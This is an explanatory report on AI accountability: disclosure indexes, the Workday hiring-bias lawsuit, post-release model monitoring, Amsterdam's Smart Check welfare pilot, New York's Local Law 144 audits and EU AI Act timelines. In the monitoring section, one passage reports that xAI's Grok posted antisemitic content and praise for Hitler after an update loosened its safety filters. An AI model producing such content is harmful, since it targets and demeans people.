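Part of the fall reflects changes to the index. Wan and colleagues revised the 100 items and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. All 14 companies in the 2024 edition had submitted reports, often containing facts they had never published. In 2025 the researchers had to gather the information on six of the 13 companies themselves, and companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher.

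Some companies did become less open, however. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Wan and colleagues list six companies whose scores fell, by 15.5 points on average. Mistral lost 37 points and Meta 29, while the other four lost fewer than seven on average. The drop from 58 to 40 therefore exaggerates how much a typical company changed, but there is no sign of the steady improvement that seemed likely after the 2024 edition.

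The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, so a bank that cares about disclosure has some choice of supplier. But a high score doesn't show that a model is safe or fair. It also doesn't guarantee that buyers get the information they most need, since none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported.

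Buyers of AI agents know even less about what they are getting. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a separate project, used public information and correspondence with developers to document 30 agents, and found that most developers shared little about safety, evaluations or effects on society. A safety report on the underlying model is not enough, because an agent's actions also depend on the application developer's software. If the bank's assistant could also email candidates and cancel interviews, the bank would need tests of those actions.

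### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California is testing whether a supplier can be liable for discrimination in its customers' hiring. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which makes software that employers use to handle job applications, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He claims the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

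Mobley sued the supplier, Workday, rather than the employers. US discrimination law mainly binds employers, so he needed a legal theory that would extend it to Workday. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. In July 2024 she rejected his claim of intentional discrimination and his argument that Workday was an employment agency. But she allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent.

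The federal laws in the case cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. If an employer hands over part of a traditional hiring task, such as rejecting candidates, to another company, that company can be an agent and liable in its own right. By this reasoning, a spreadsheet maker would not be liable when an employer uses its software to sort applicants, because the spreadsheet only applies the employer's rule. The more of the evaluation a product performs, the stronger the argument that its supplier is liable. The remaining claim is disparate impact, meaning that the software disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to.

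In May 2025 the judge preliminarily certified a collective action on the age claim, which meant other applicants could be notified and choose to join. More than 15,000 joined. In June 2026 she also allowed claims under California law to proceed because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants with claims about race, sex, age and disability. On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed this and asked the judge to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Two companies built the three disputed features, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure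 them. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people.

These arguments rely on the same division of labour that makes such systems hard to audit. Applicants can't easily prove that a feature scored their application, since they never saw the employer's settings. The collective action is based on age, but the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data that Workday and others handed over contain no ages.

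Workday also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that used a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that did not. This is weak evidence that the features are harmless, because people who join a lawsuit about rejection will mostly report rejections wherever they applied. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants advanced, with and without the features.

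The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated or whether Workday was in fact the employers' agent. If the judge refuses to let the applicants sue as a group, the agent theory could survive but have little practical effect, because few people can afford to prove how a hiring system works in a lawsuit over one job.

### People who could spot the harm

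The people best placed to notice a problem often work outside the firms that could fix it. A labeller who speaks English as a second language might see at once that an instruction to prefer polished English will penalise people with a similar background. Deng and colleagues find that labellers seldom receive training in spotting such problems. Those who do notice one usually work to tight deadlines for a vendor or platform that separates them from the AI team. Early studies found that practitioners saw labelling as low-status work and overlooked what labellers knew. Some companies have since revised pay, offered mental-health support and improved communication between labellers and engineers.

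Experts in the field where a company will use a system have more status but less time. An occupational psychologist could tell the bank whether polished writing predicts success in the job it is filling. Practitioners in two recent studies tried to involve outside experts in evaluating models, but schedules clashed and budgets were too small. In health care, privacy rules also made it hard for developers to show their data to clinicians. Experts may also want changes that a company would rather not make. Some who advised on medical AI worried that pressure to launch quickly conflicted with standards of patient care.

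Companies invite users to test products more often than they did before 2023, but mostly through user researchers and after settling the main features. At that stage, users can report faults but can hardly question whether the product should exist. Leaders may also hesitate to show unfinished systems to outsiders, and limits on collecting demographic data make it harder to recruit people from marginalised groups.

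Even good user research could miss the main problem with the recruitment assistant. The users are recruiters, who may be pleased with a shorter pile of CVs, but the people it can harm are applicants. Applicants are not customers of any firm in the chain, so customer support will not collect their complaints. The bank could show every applicant the work history that the assistant extracted from their CV and ask for corrections. This would catch the misread date cheaply, but it would not reveal a bias in how the model judges writing.

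### Contracts, shared documents and legal duties

The bank could start by using its contract to require the developer to supply score breakdowns for a yearly audit, give notice before changing the foundation model, and pay part of any compensation. Deng and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which leading firms had added responsible-AI criteria to their purchasing. A large bank can probably get these terms from a small developer, but a small employer may have no bargaining power. The developer may also have to accept the model provider's standard terms, and it can't promise the bank information that it has no right to receive. Applicants are not parties to the contract, so the two companies can agree on who pays for a harm without making it any easier to detect.

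Shared documentation would help buyers who can't negotiate. Each firm could pass on a model card for its component, and the next firm could add to it. But cards go out of date, as described earlier, and suppliers object that too much detail would expose trade secrets. Even accurate cards for every component may not be enough to predict how the whole system behaves. Hopkins and colleagues compare AI components to ingredients blended into a soup, because nobody can separate their effects in the finished product. Someone therefore still has to test the assembled product.

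The law can impose duties that a supplier would not accept voluntarily. The EU AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk and divides the duties between provider and deployer. Once those rules apply, the application developer, as provider of the assistant, will have to test and document it and give the bank instructions. The bank, as deployer, will have to follow them, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it. Companies that supply components for a high-risk system must generally agree in writing to give its provider the information and technical access it needs, so the developer could learn more about those components than it can now.

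The objection is that companies don't always fit into one of two roles. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, and the bank and the developer could easily disagree about whether a new prompt and cut-off count as a substantial modification. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to each firm's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. This is fairer to a bank that could not have known about the labellers' instructions, but a firm could also reduce its responsibility by deliberately not finding out, so the rule would have to count what a firm should have known as well as what it knew.

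Courts would also need a long investigation to work out each firm's share, and a rejected applicant can't wait for or pay for one. It seems better to let the applicant claim full compensation from either the bank or the developer, and leave the companies to divide the cost under their contract. The bank may then have to pay for a fault in a model it has never seen. But it chose the assistant and can refuse to buy one without audit rights, whereas the applicant had no say.

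## Monitoring systems after release

A bank that may have to pay for a fault in a supplier's model has good reason to monitor the model after it goes live. Monitoring means measuring a system's inputs, outputs and results while people are using it. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* that machine-learning systems fail silently, by making wrong decisions instead of crashing. The bank's loan model, for example, will still give every applicant a score when the scores no longer predict who will repay.

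### How a system that passed its tests goes wrong

Drift can affect a system's inputs or how they relate to outcomes. If the bank starts advertising to students, the inputs change. The model may still score each type of applicant as well as before, but if it was always poor at scoring students, its overall error rate will rise. If interest rates go up, the relationship changes, because someone with the same income and debts now has less left over for repayments. The model then makes mistakes about people it used to score correctly.

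New users, such as chatbot customers who write in dialect, can expose weaknesses that were there from the start.

A system can also distort the data it later learns from, which is called a feedback loop. Suppose 5% of benefit claims contain errors in both the north and the south of a city. If a model sends 400 checks north and 100 south, inspectors will find about 20 errors in the north and five in the south. A model that learns from those counts will rate the north as four times as risky and send even more checks there. In its advice on re-examining welfare claims, *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit recommends adding random samples, which show how common errors are in each area regardless of the model's predictions.

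Retraining can cause problems even without such a loop. One team told Leest and colleagues that its model had adapted to a temporary event in the training data, then performed worse once the event ended.

Finally, a supplier can update the model a product runs on. Stanford HAI reports that in July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic posts and praise for Hitler shortly after an update that relaxed its safety filters. xAI removed the posts and temporarily suspended Grok's text replies. xAI controlled both the model and the product, but a bank that rents its chatbot's model may not hear about an update. The bank can repeat its release tests whenever the supplier announces a new version, and ask the chatbot a fixed set of questions every day to detect unannounced changes.

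### From a log entry to a correction

Suppose 5% of the bank's loan applicants are paid weekly, and a payroll company changes the format of the data it sends. The bank's software now reads a week's pay as a month's, so these applicants look much poorer than they are. A typical monitoring pipeline would deal with the fault like this:

1. The system logs each application's inputs, score and decision, along with the version of the model.
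2. Software regularly compares recent applications with a baseline, such as the data the bank used to test the model. It counts blank fields, looks for impossible values and calculates a drift statistic for the scores and for each input.
3. If a statistic passes a set threshold, the software alerts the engineer on duty.
4. The engineer looks for the cause by comparing groups of applicants, checking recent changes to data and code, and asking colleagues whether an outside event could explain the shift.
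5. The model's owner chooses an action. For a harmless change, this may only mean updating the baseline. Here the bank should repair the data feed, send weekly-paid applicants to a loan officer in the meantime, and reconsider everyone it wrongly refused.
6. When the loans mature, the bank compares its predictions with actual repayments, which may reveal problems that the drift statistic missed.

Diagnosing a problem in a released system can take a long time. Leest and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from six organisations, including banks and online retailers. Data problems, such as tables that had not refreshed, were the most common type of failure and came up in six of the groups. One team spent "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting in its source data. Another took a few months to notice that a filter was discarding a quarter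 of its data.

Only two of the groups had diagrams of how data flowed through their systems. Teams kept records of changes to code and settings, but their software didn't link those records to alerts, so an engineer had to search for a change made around the time of the alert. The researchers relied on what people told them and didn't inspect dashboards or incident records, so they may have missed some of what teams do.

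### What a drift statistic can miss

Banks often measure drift in scores with the population stability index (PSI). It sorts scores into bins and compares the share of people in each bin now with the share in the baseline:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

As a rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large one. These thresholds don't reflect how much harm a change does.

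In the example, the model used to put 50% of applicants in the low-risk bin, 30% in the middle and 20% in the high-risk bin. The fault moves the weekly-paid 5% from low risk to high risk:

| Predicted risk | Old share | New share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 45% | 0.005 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |

The index is about 0.016, which is too low to trigger an alarm, even though the bank may now be refusing nearly everyone in the group. The index would reach 0.1 only if about 13% of all applicants moved from low risk to high risk.

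The bank could calculate the index separately for weekly-paid applicants. If their shares went from 98/1/1 to 1/1/98, the index would be 8.9, an obvious change. But the bank would have to think of monitoring this group before the fault occurred. Small groups also produce false alarms. With ten bins and only 50 recent applicants, the index averages about 0.18 even if nothing has changed.

Four of the focus groups tracked some metrics separately for subgroups, such as countries or types of customer. The researchers' catalogue of the information that teams record doesn't mention fairness metrics. A company that already splits its figures by country has most of the software it needs to split them by sex or ethnicity, but it still needs data on those traits.

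### Too many alerts

Suppose the bank checks 60 inputs for each of ten groups every day, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm. That makes 600 checks and an average of six false alarms a day. If a real fault occurs once a month, the engineer on duty will see about 180 false alarms for every real one, and will probably stop reading them carefully.

*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a survey of 91 practitioners around the world, finds that monitoring adds to their workload and causes alert fatigue, and that they struggle to set thresholds. Nirujan and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Leest's team as evidence that alert fatigue can lead people to disable monitors. The team's 2025 account is milder, since only two of the seven focus groups complained of many false positives. Alert fatigue is a real problem, but these studies don't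 show how many companies have it.

In cloud computing, monitoring can produce more alerts than engineers can check. *AlertGuardian* (2026) describes an online gaming platform whose monitoring rules generated about 300,000 alerts a day. A filter removed 95% of them, leaving about ten a minute. Other software then decided each minute whether an engineer needed to act. It was right 98% of the time, which still meant about 29 wrong decisions a day. These alerts concerned servers and software, where faults are usually easier to identify than in a model's decisions.

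One of the focus-group teams reduces false alarms by reacting only when several signals change together, such as more blank fields and a shift in predictions. If two independent checks each have a 1% chance of a false alarm, both will give one together only 0.01% of the time. But the team will also miss more real faults. If each check detects 80% of them, both will detect only 64%.

Researchers have worked more on some of these problems than on others. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, lists 15 sources that report trouble with alert quality and thresholds and 19 that offer ways to deal with it. It lists 19 that report difficulty choosing between competing aims in monitoring, such as wider coverage and lower cost, but only nine that address it. The bank therefore has many methods for calculating a threshold but less help in deciding whether its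 engineers should spend their time on missed fraud or on unfair refusals.

### Outcomes that come late or never come

Drift statistics are only a substitute for knowing whether the model's decisions are right. The bank learns that two years late for the loans it grants, and it never learns it for the loans it refuses.

A useful prediction can prevent the event it predicts. If a hospital's model flags a patient as likely to be readmitted and a nurse's follow-up call keeps the patient well, the prediction looks like a false alarm in the records.

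Suppose the bank's model flags 1,000 borrowers as likely to miss a payment, and the bank offers each a lower instalment. Without the offer, 400 would have missed a payment, but with it only 200 do. The model's precision was 40%, but it appears to be 20%. If the bank retrains the model on these records, it will rate such borrowers as fairly safe, and the bank may then stop helping them.

One solution is to leave a small random group, known as a holdout, untreated. If the bank withholds the offer from 100 of the 1,000, about 40 of them will miss a payment, and the bank can estimate the true precision to within about ten percentage points. However, about 20 of those 40 would have paid with the bank's help. Teams in two of the focus groups used holdouts, but teams in two others could not because of regulation or business risk. One team instead asked affected customers whether its intervention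 had been appropriate. This harms nobody, although customers may not know what would have happened without it.

### Radiology reports as a substitute for outcomes

Medical imaging offers a partial remedy, because a radiologist usually writes a report on the same scan that the AI has analysed. Assess-AI, a registry run by the American College of Radiology (ACR), uses these reports to monitor imaging AI in many hospitals and clinics (Nirujan and colleagues; Coombs and colleagues, 2026). A language model extracts the diagnosis from radiology reports that no longer identify the patient and compares it with the AI's prediction. When the two differ, hospital staff can review the case and send the correct answer to the registry.

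This lets a hospital check its AI without waiting for each patient's outcome. Pooling results from many sites should also help a hospital tell whether a problem is local or affects everyone who uses the product.

The language model can extract the wrong diagnosis from a report, and this matters most for rare conditions. Suppose 100 of 10,000 scans show bleeding in the brain, and the model wrongly finds bleeding in 1% of the other 9,900 reports. That adds 99 false cases to the 100 real ones, so an imaging AI that found every bleed would seem to miss about half of them. Someone therefore has to check the disagreements by hand. A radiologist who saw the AI's answer before writing the report may also have repeated its mistake, and the comparison would then show agreement. When a bank refuses an applicant, it has no equivalent of the radiologist's report unless it pays a loan officer to assess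 some applications without seeing the score.

Many hospitals have not tested their predictive models on data from their own patients. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association and found that 65% of hospitals used such models. Of these, 61% had tested them for accuracy on local data and 44% for bias. Hospitals with higher profit margins were more likely to run these tests, which suggests that poorer hospitals are less able to find out whether a model suits their patients. Testing may have become more common since the survey.

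### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam learned from live monitoring that a correction for bias had not lasted. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* later obtained several versions of the model and data on its results. Lighthouse Reports explains the analysis in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, and the Pulitzer Center republished the story as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

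Until then, caseworkers had read every application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records and visit people's homes unannounced. More than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped the model would flag fewer people, find a higher proportion of real errors and save €2.4 million a year. It also wanted to avoid another scandal. Nearly 35,000 Dutch parents had been wrongly accused of childcare-benefit fraud after the national government used an algorithm to create risk profiles, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021.

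The city took many precautions. Its developers chose a model that shows how each of its 15 inputs affects the score, and they left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. According to the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, it assessed the effects on privacy and human rights and trained staff not to trust the model too much. One employee would check each flagged application, another would investigate and a third would make the decision. The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's personal data commission approved the project.

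The city dropped some of the algorithm's inputs, including age, on the advice of the Participation Council, a 15-member body of welfare recipients and their advocates. In March 2022 the council called for an end to the project, arguing that using an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city continued.

### A correction that did not last

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. It wanted the model to wrongly flag the same share of people in each group. The original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

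Another fairness metric would have given the opposite result. Among the people the model flagged, 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch had done nothing that warranted investigation, so a flag was less reliable for Dutch applicants. The city preferred its own measure because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly.

It also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before they automate a task. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction and were more likely to investigate Dutch nationals and women needlessly.

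To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data, much as in the earlier reweighing example. Among past applicants whose cases had warranted investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. They did the reverse for the other applicants. The gap between nationalities almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The correction made the model less fair to full-time parents, but the city had not checked for that bias.

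In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model in a pilot of about three months. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better than they were at picking the right ones. The bias also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than people of other nationalities.

Part of the explanation is that more than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the cut-off was probably too low, so the model flagged too many people. The city could easily have raised the cut-off. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though chance may have contributed. If the model had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, the gap would be 2.2 percentage points, with a margin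 of error of about three points.

The accounts also differ on what the caseworkers did during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model completely replaced their screening, while the article republished by the Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing the same applications. Without that review, the city could not tell whether the model was more or less biased than its staff would have been on the same cases.

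### Whether stopping was a failure

In early November 2023 an academic adviser to the project recommended ending it, according to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform. The adviser argued that the model risked automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown enough need for the model to justify that risk. The project team wanted about another year to improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot later that month. He afterwards explained that an algorithm with such a large bias would have been very hard to justify. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

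Critics see the project as a failure of responsible AI. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, said the city had used every tool the field recommends on "fundamentally a bad idea". He had warned before the pilot that reweighting by nationality could leave bias against smaller groups, such as migrant women. The people the system would judge had objected a year earlier, and elected city council members heard about the pilot only in the month the city planned to start it.

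The more favourable reading is that the city set out what it would measure, measured it on real cases, and stopped using the model within months when the results were bad. It also gave journalists enough access to check its work. If the city had relied on the tests before release, it would have kept an unfair model that had appeared fair in those tests.

Monitoring worked because the city had chosen a fairness metric in advance, had the data to calculate it, and had an official with the power to stop the system. But the pilot affected real applicants, and the city could have found the same problem by first testing the corrected model silently on new applications, as it had done with the original. The Participation Council also objected to the city using such a system at all, even an unbiased one, and monitoring could not resolve that objection.

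Stopping the pilot also returned applicants to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, described the outcome as "a bit like no decision". The city government (Gemeente Amsterdam) announced a trial in a 2024 letter to the council, *Afdoening motie 780*, that would add random checks to its usual investigations to learn whether bias affects enforcement. Random checks are a sensible way to test human judgement, and they can also break a model's feedback loop. The city has also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by mid-2025 had postponed it several times.

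The city's Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, last updated in September 2025, marks the system as out of use. The entry still lists greater accuracy than staff and more equal treatment among the model's advantages, although the pilot's results contradicted both.

### Incidents and how firms respond

Amsterdam found its problem during a pilot, but many failures become known only when the press reports them. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. A separate monitor from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collects news reports automatically and recorded 435 incidents in January 2026.

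Both counts are rising fast, but this doesn't show that a typical system has become more dangerous, because people use AI far more than they did and journalists pay it more attention. The AI Incident Database also relies heavily on English-language media, and both counts leave out silent failures. If the payroll fault led the bank to refuse 500 people, each would see only their own refusal, and there might be no story to report.

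In each of the two years, 8% of organisations in the AI Index survey reported an AI incident. Among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The low 8% figure is only partly reassuring, because a company that doesn't monitor its systems may have had incidents without knowing it.

Firms also rated their own response to incidents less highly than before:

| Rating of own response | 2024 | 2025 |
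|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 28% | 18% |
| Good | 39% | 24% |
| Satisfactory | 19% | 32% |
| Needs improvement | 13% | 21% |

If only firms that had incidents answered this question, the 2025 figures cover about 40 organisations, and the fall in "excellent" ratings could easily be chance. The combined share of "excellent" and "good" ratings fell from 67% to 42%, which is harder to dismiss as chance, though the two years had different samples. Firms may be responding less well, or they may be facing harder incidents, such as those involving AI agents. They may also be judging themselves more strictly, in which case the lower ratings would be a sign of progress.

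## Laws and outside audits across thousands of organisations

Amsterdam stopped Smart Check because officials had chosen a fairness measure in advance and acted on a bad result. A law that requires fairness of every organisation must also work for organisations that would prefer not to measure it. Lawmakers can't choose a metric with each team, so they write one definition for thousands of different systems, which a small number of officials must then check. New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial AI. Its Local Law 144, which covers hiring software, took effect in July 2023.

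### Who Local Law 144 covers

The law applies to employers and employment agencies in the city that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions. The tool must use machine learning or a similar technique to produce a simple output, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation to interview someone. Software that only transcribes an interview doesn't count.

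The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits this to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

Whether the law covers the bank's recruitment assistant therefore depends on how the recruiters use it. If the assistant's score counts for 40% of the decision and two other criteria count for 30% each, the bank needs an audit. If all three count equally, it doesn't, although the software and its biases are the same. The bank works out these weights itself, and an applicant cannot check them.

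### The audit and the impact ratio

A covered employer may use a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the supplier. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and then its impact ratio:

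Impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

In one of the department's examples, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%). White applicants have the highest rate, so the ratio for Black applicants is their rate divided by the white rate, or 0.84. The bank's recruitment assistant, which recommended 22% of majority applicants and 12% of minority applicants, would have a ratio of 0.55.

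US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the "four-fifths rule". Local Law 144 sets no such threshold. In another of the department's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit" and the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. Under this law, an employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

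The auditor makes separate comparisons by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, which produces some very small groups. In one of the department's examples, the tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data but must explain why and still report its numbers.

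When a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a large gap among the highest scorers. Suppose 500 people from each of two groups apply to an employer and 250 from each score above the median, so the ratio between the two groups' shares is 1. If the employer then interviews the 100 highest scorers and 80 of them come from one group, that group's interview rate is 16% and the other's is 4%, a ratio of 0.25.

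The required audit also doesn't cover age or disability, two of the traits in the Workday lawsuit. It doesn't test whether the tool finds good employees either, and even a tool that picked applicants at random would have ratios close to 1.

The employer must post a summary of the results in the employment section of its website, with the source of the data and the figures for each group. The summary must stay there for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool. The employer must also notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool and explain how to request an alternative, though it doesn't have to provide one. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

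### 391 employers and 18 audits

Five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues tried to find these documents (*Null Compliance*, 2024). They trained 155 students at Cornell University to search as job applicants would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice.

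These figures don't prove mass disobedience, because nobody outside a company knows whether the law applies to it. The share of covered employers that had posted an audit would be about 10% if half of those 267 employers used covered tools, but 100% if only 14 did. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders can't tell whether a company is breaking the law or exempt from it. Of the 26 companies that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and another had stopped using such tools for New York jobs.

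Some companies may also have hidden bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer in New York had taken down a report that showed two ratios below 0.8, although it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

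An employer can have good financial reasons to withhold an audit. The maximum fine for a single continuous violation is $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.55 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. The law does not protect employers that publish their audits against such a case.

The study was limited mostly to employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students couldn't see notices that companies send only to applicants. More audits have appeared since. Metaxa and colleagues (2025) collected all they could find that were published by early November 2024, 116 in total, and describe extensive difficulties in locating them and extracting their data. Someone deciding where to apply is unlikely to make the same effort.

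### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, but when state auditors rang its 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that one caller was advised to complain to the employer instead.

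Even a perfect helpline would have brought in few complaints, because applicants learn that a tool is being used from the employer's notice, and an employer that considers itself exempt doesn't send one.

The department also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, some involving the independence of a company's auditor or the data. The department took the 32 names from Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union publications that listed companies with published audits, so its review did not cover companies that had published none.

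The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and help from the city's technology office. But it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the state auditors found that it had this power and rarely used it.

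The department has become more assertive in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. It has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use, and it defends companies in such investigations, so it benefits when clients worry about them. In August the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, still described "enforcement gaps" in the law. A penalty against an employer that had never posted an audit would be better evidence of change than a larger budget.

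The city could solve much of the problem by requiring every large employer to file a short statement on whether it uses such tools and, if it claims an exemption, why. A false statement would then be a violation that officials could prove, whereas now they have to work out what it means when an employer discloses nothing.

### How the EU AI Act uses technical standards

The EU AI Act is much broader than Local Law 144. It sets duties for high-risk systems, including those that score loan applicants or job candidates. The provider must manage risks, check its training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, keep records, make human oversight possible and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. These duties are more specific than a company's principles, but a team still can't test whether, for example, 91% accuracy is appropriate.

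Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. The European Commission asks Europe's standards bodies to write them, and committees of experts from companies, governments and other groups agree on the text. Once the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means a regulator must treat the company as meeting the corresponding duty unless there is evidence that it doesn't. A company may instead prove compliance in its own way, but few would choose the extra legal risk.

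The Commission asked in May 2023 for the standards to be ready by the end of April 2025, but the committees missed that deadline. They had started more than a year before the Act was final, and many countries and interests had to agree. The subject was also difficult. Product standards usually deal with physical dangers that engineers can measure, such as how hot a kettle's handle may get. A standard on bias raises the disputes about metrics and groups described earlier, which more engineering can't settle.

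The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021 that standards bodies would make many of the real decisions under the EU's AI Act, although they had little experience of fundamental rights and were hard for the public to influence. A large technology company can pay staff to attend standards meetings for years, which a charity for migrant workers can seldom afford. But members of parliament couldn't have written a usable testing procedure for every kind of system.

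### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that companies were worried about this date because they lacked sufficient standards and guidelines. The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties, partly so that companies would have this material first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The Omnibus entered into force on July 27, six days before the old deadline (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). It also changed the rule on sensitive data discussed earlier and added two bans.

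In December 2026 the main parts of the Act stand as follows:

| Obligation | Applies from | In force now? |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans, such as on most systems that infer employees' emotions | February 2, 2025 | Yes |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Yes |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot | August 2, 2026 | Yes |
| Bans on systems that create intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | December 2, 2026 | Yes |
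| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit scoring | December 2, 2027 | No |
| Duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2, 2028 | No |

The Commission's AI Office has also been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since August 2026. Tech Jacks Solutions, a vendor that tracks the Act, noted in May that the political deal left this date unchanged.

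A European bank has to tell customers that its debt chatbot is a machine, but the EU AI Act doesn't yet require the bank to check its loan model for bias. Equality and data-protection law still apply to the model. When the Act's new duties begin in December 2027, systems already on the market will mostly be exempt unless their design later changes significantly, so companies have some incentive to launch before then.

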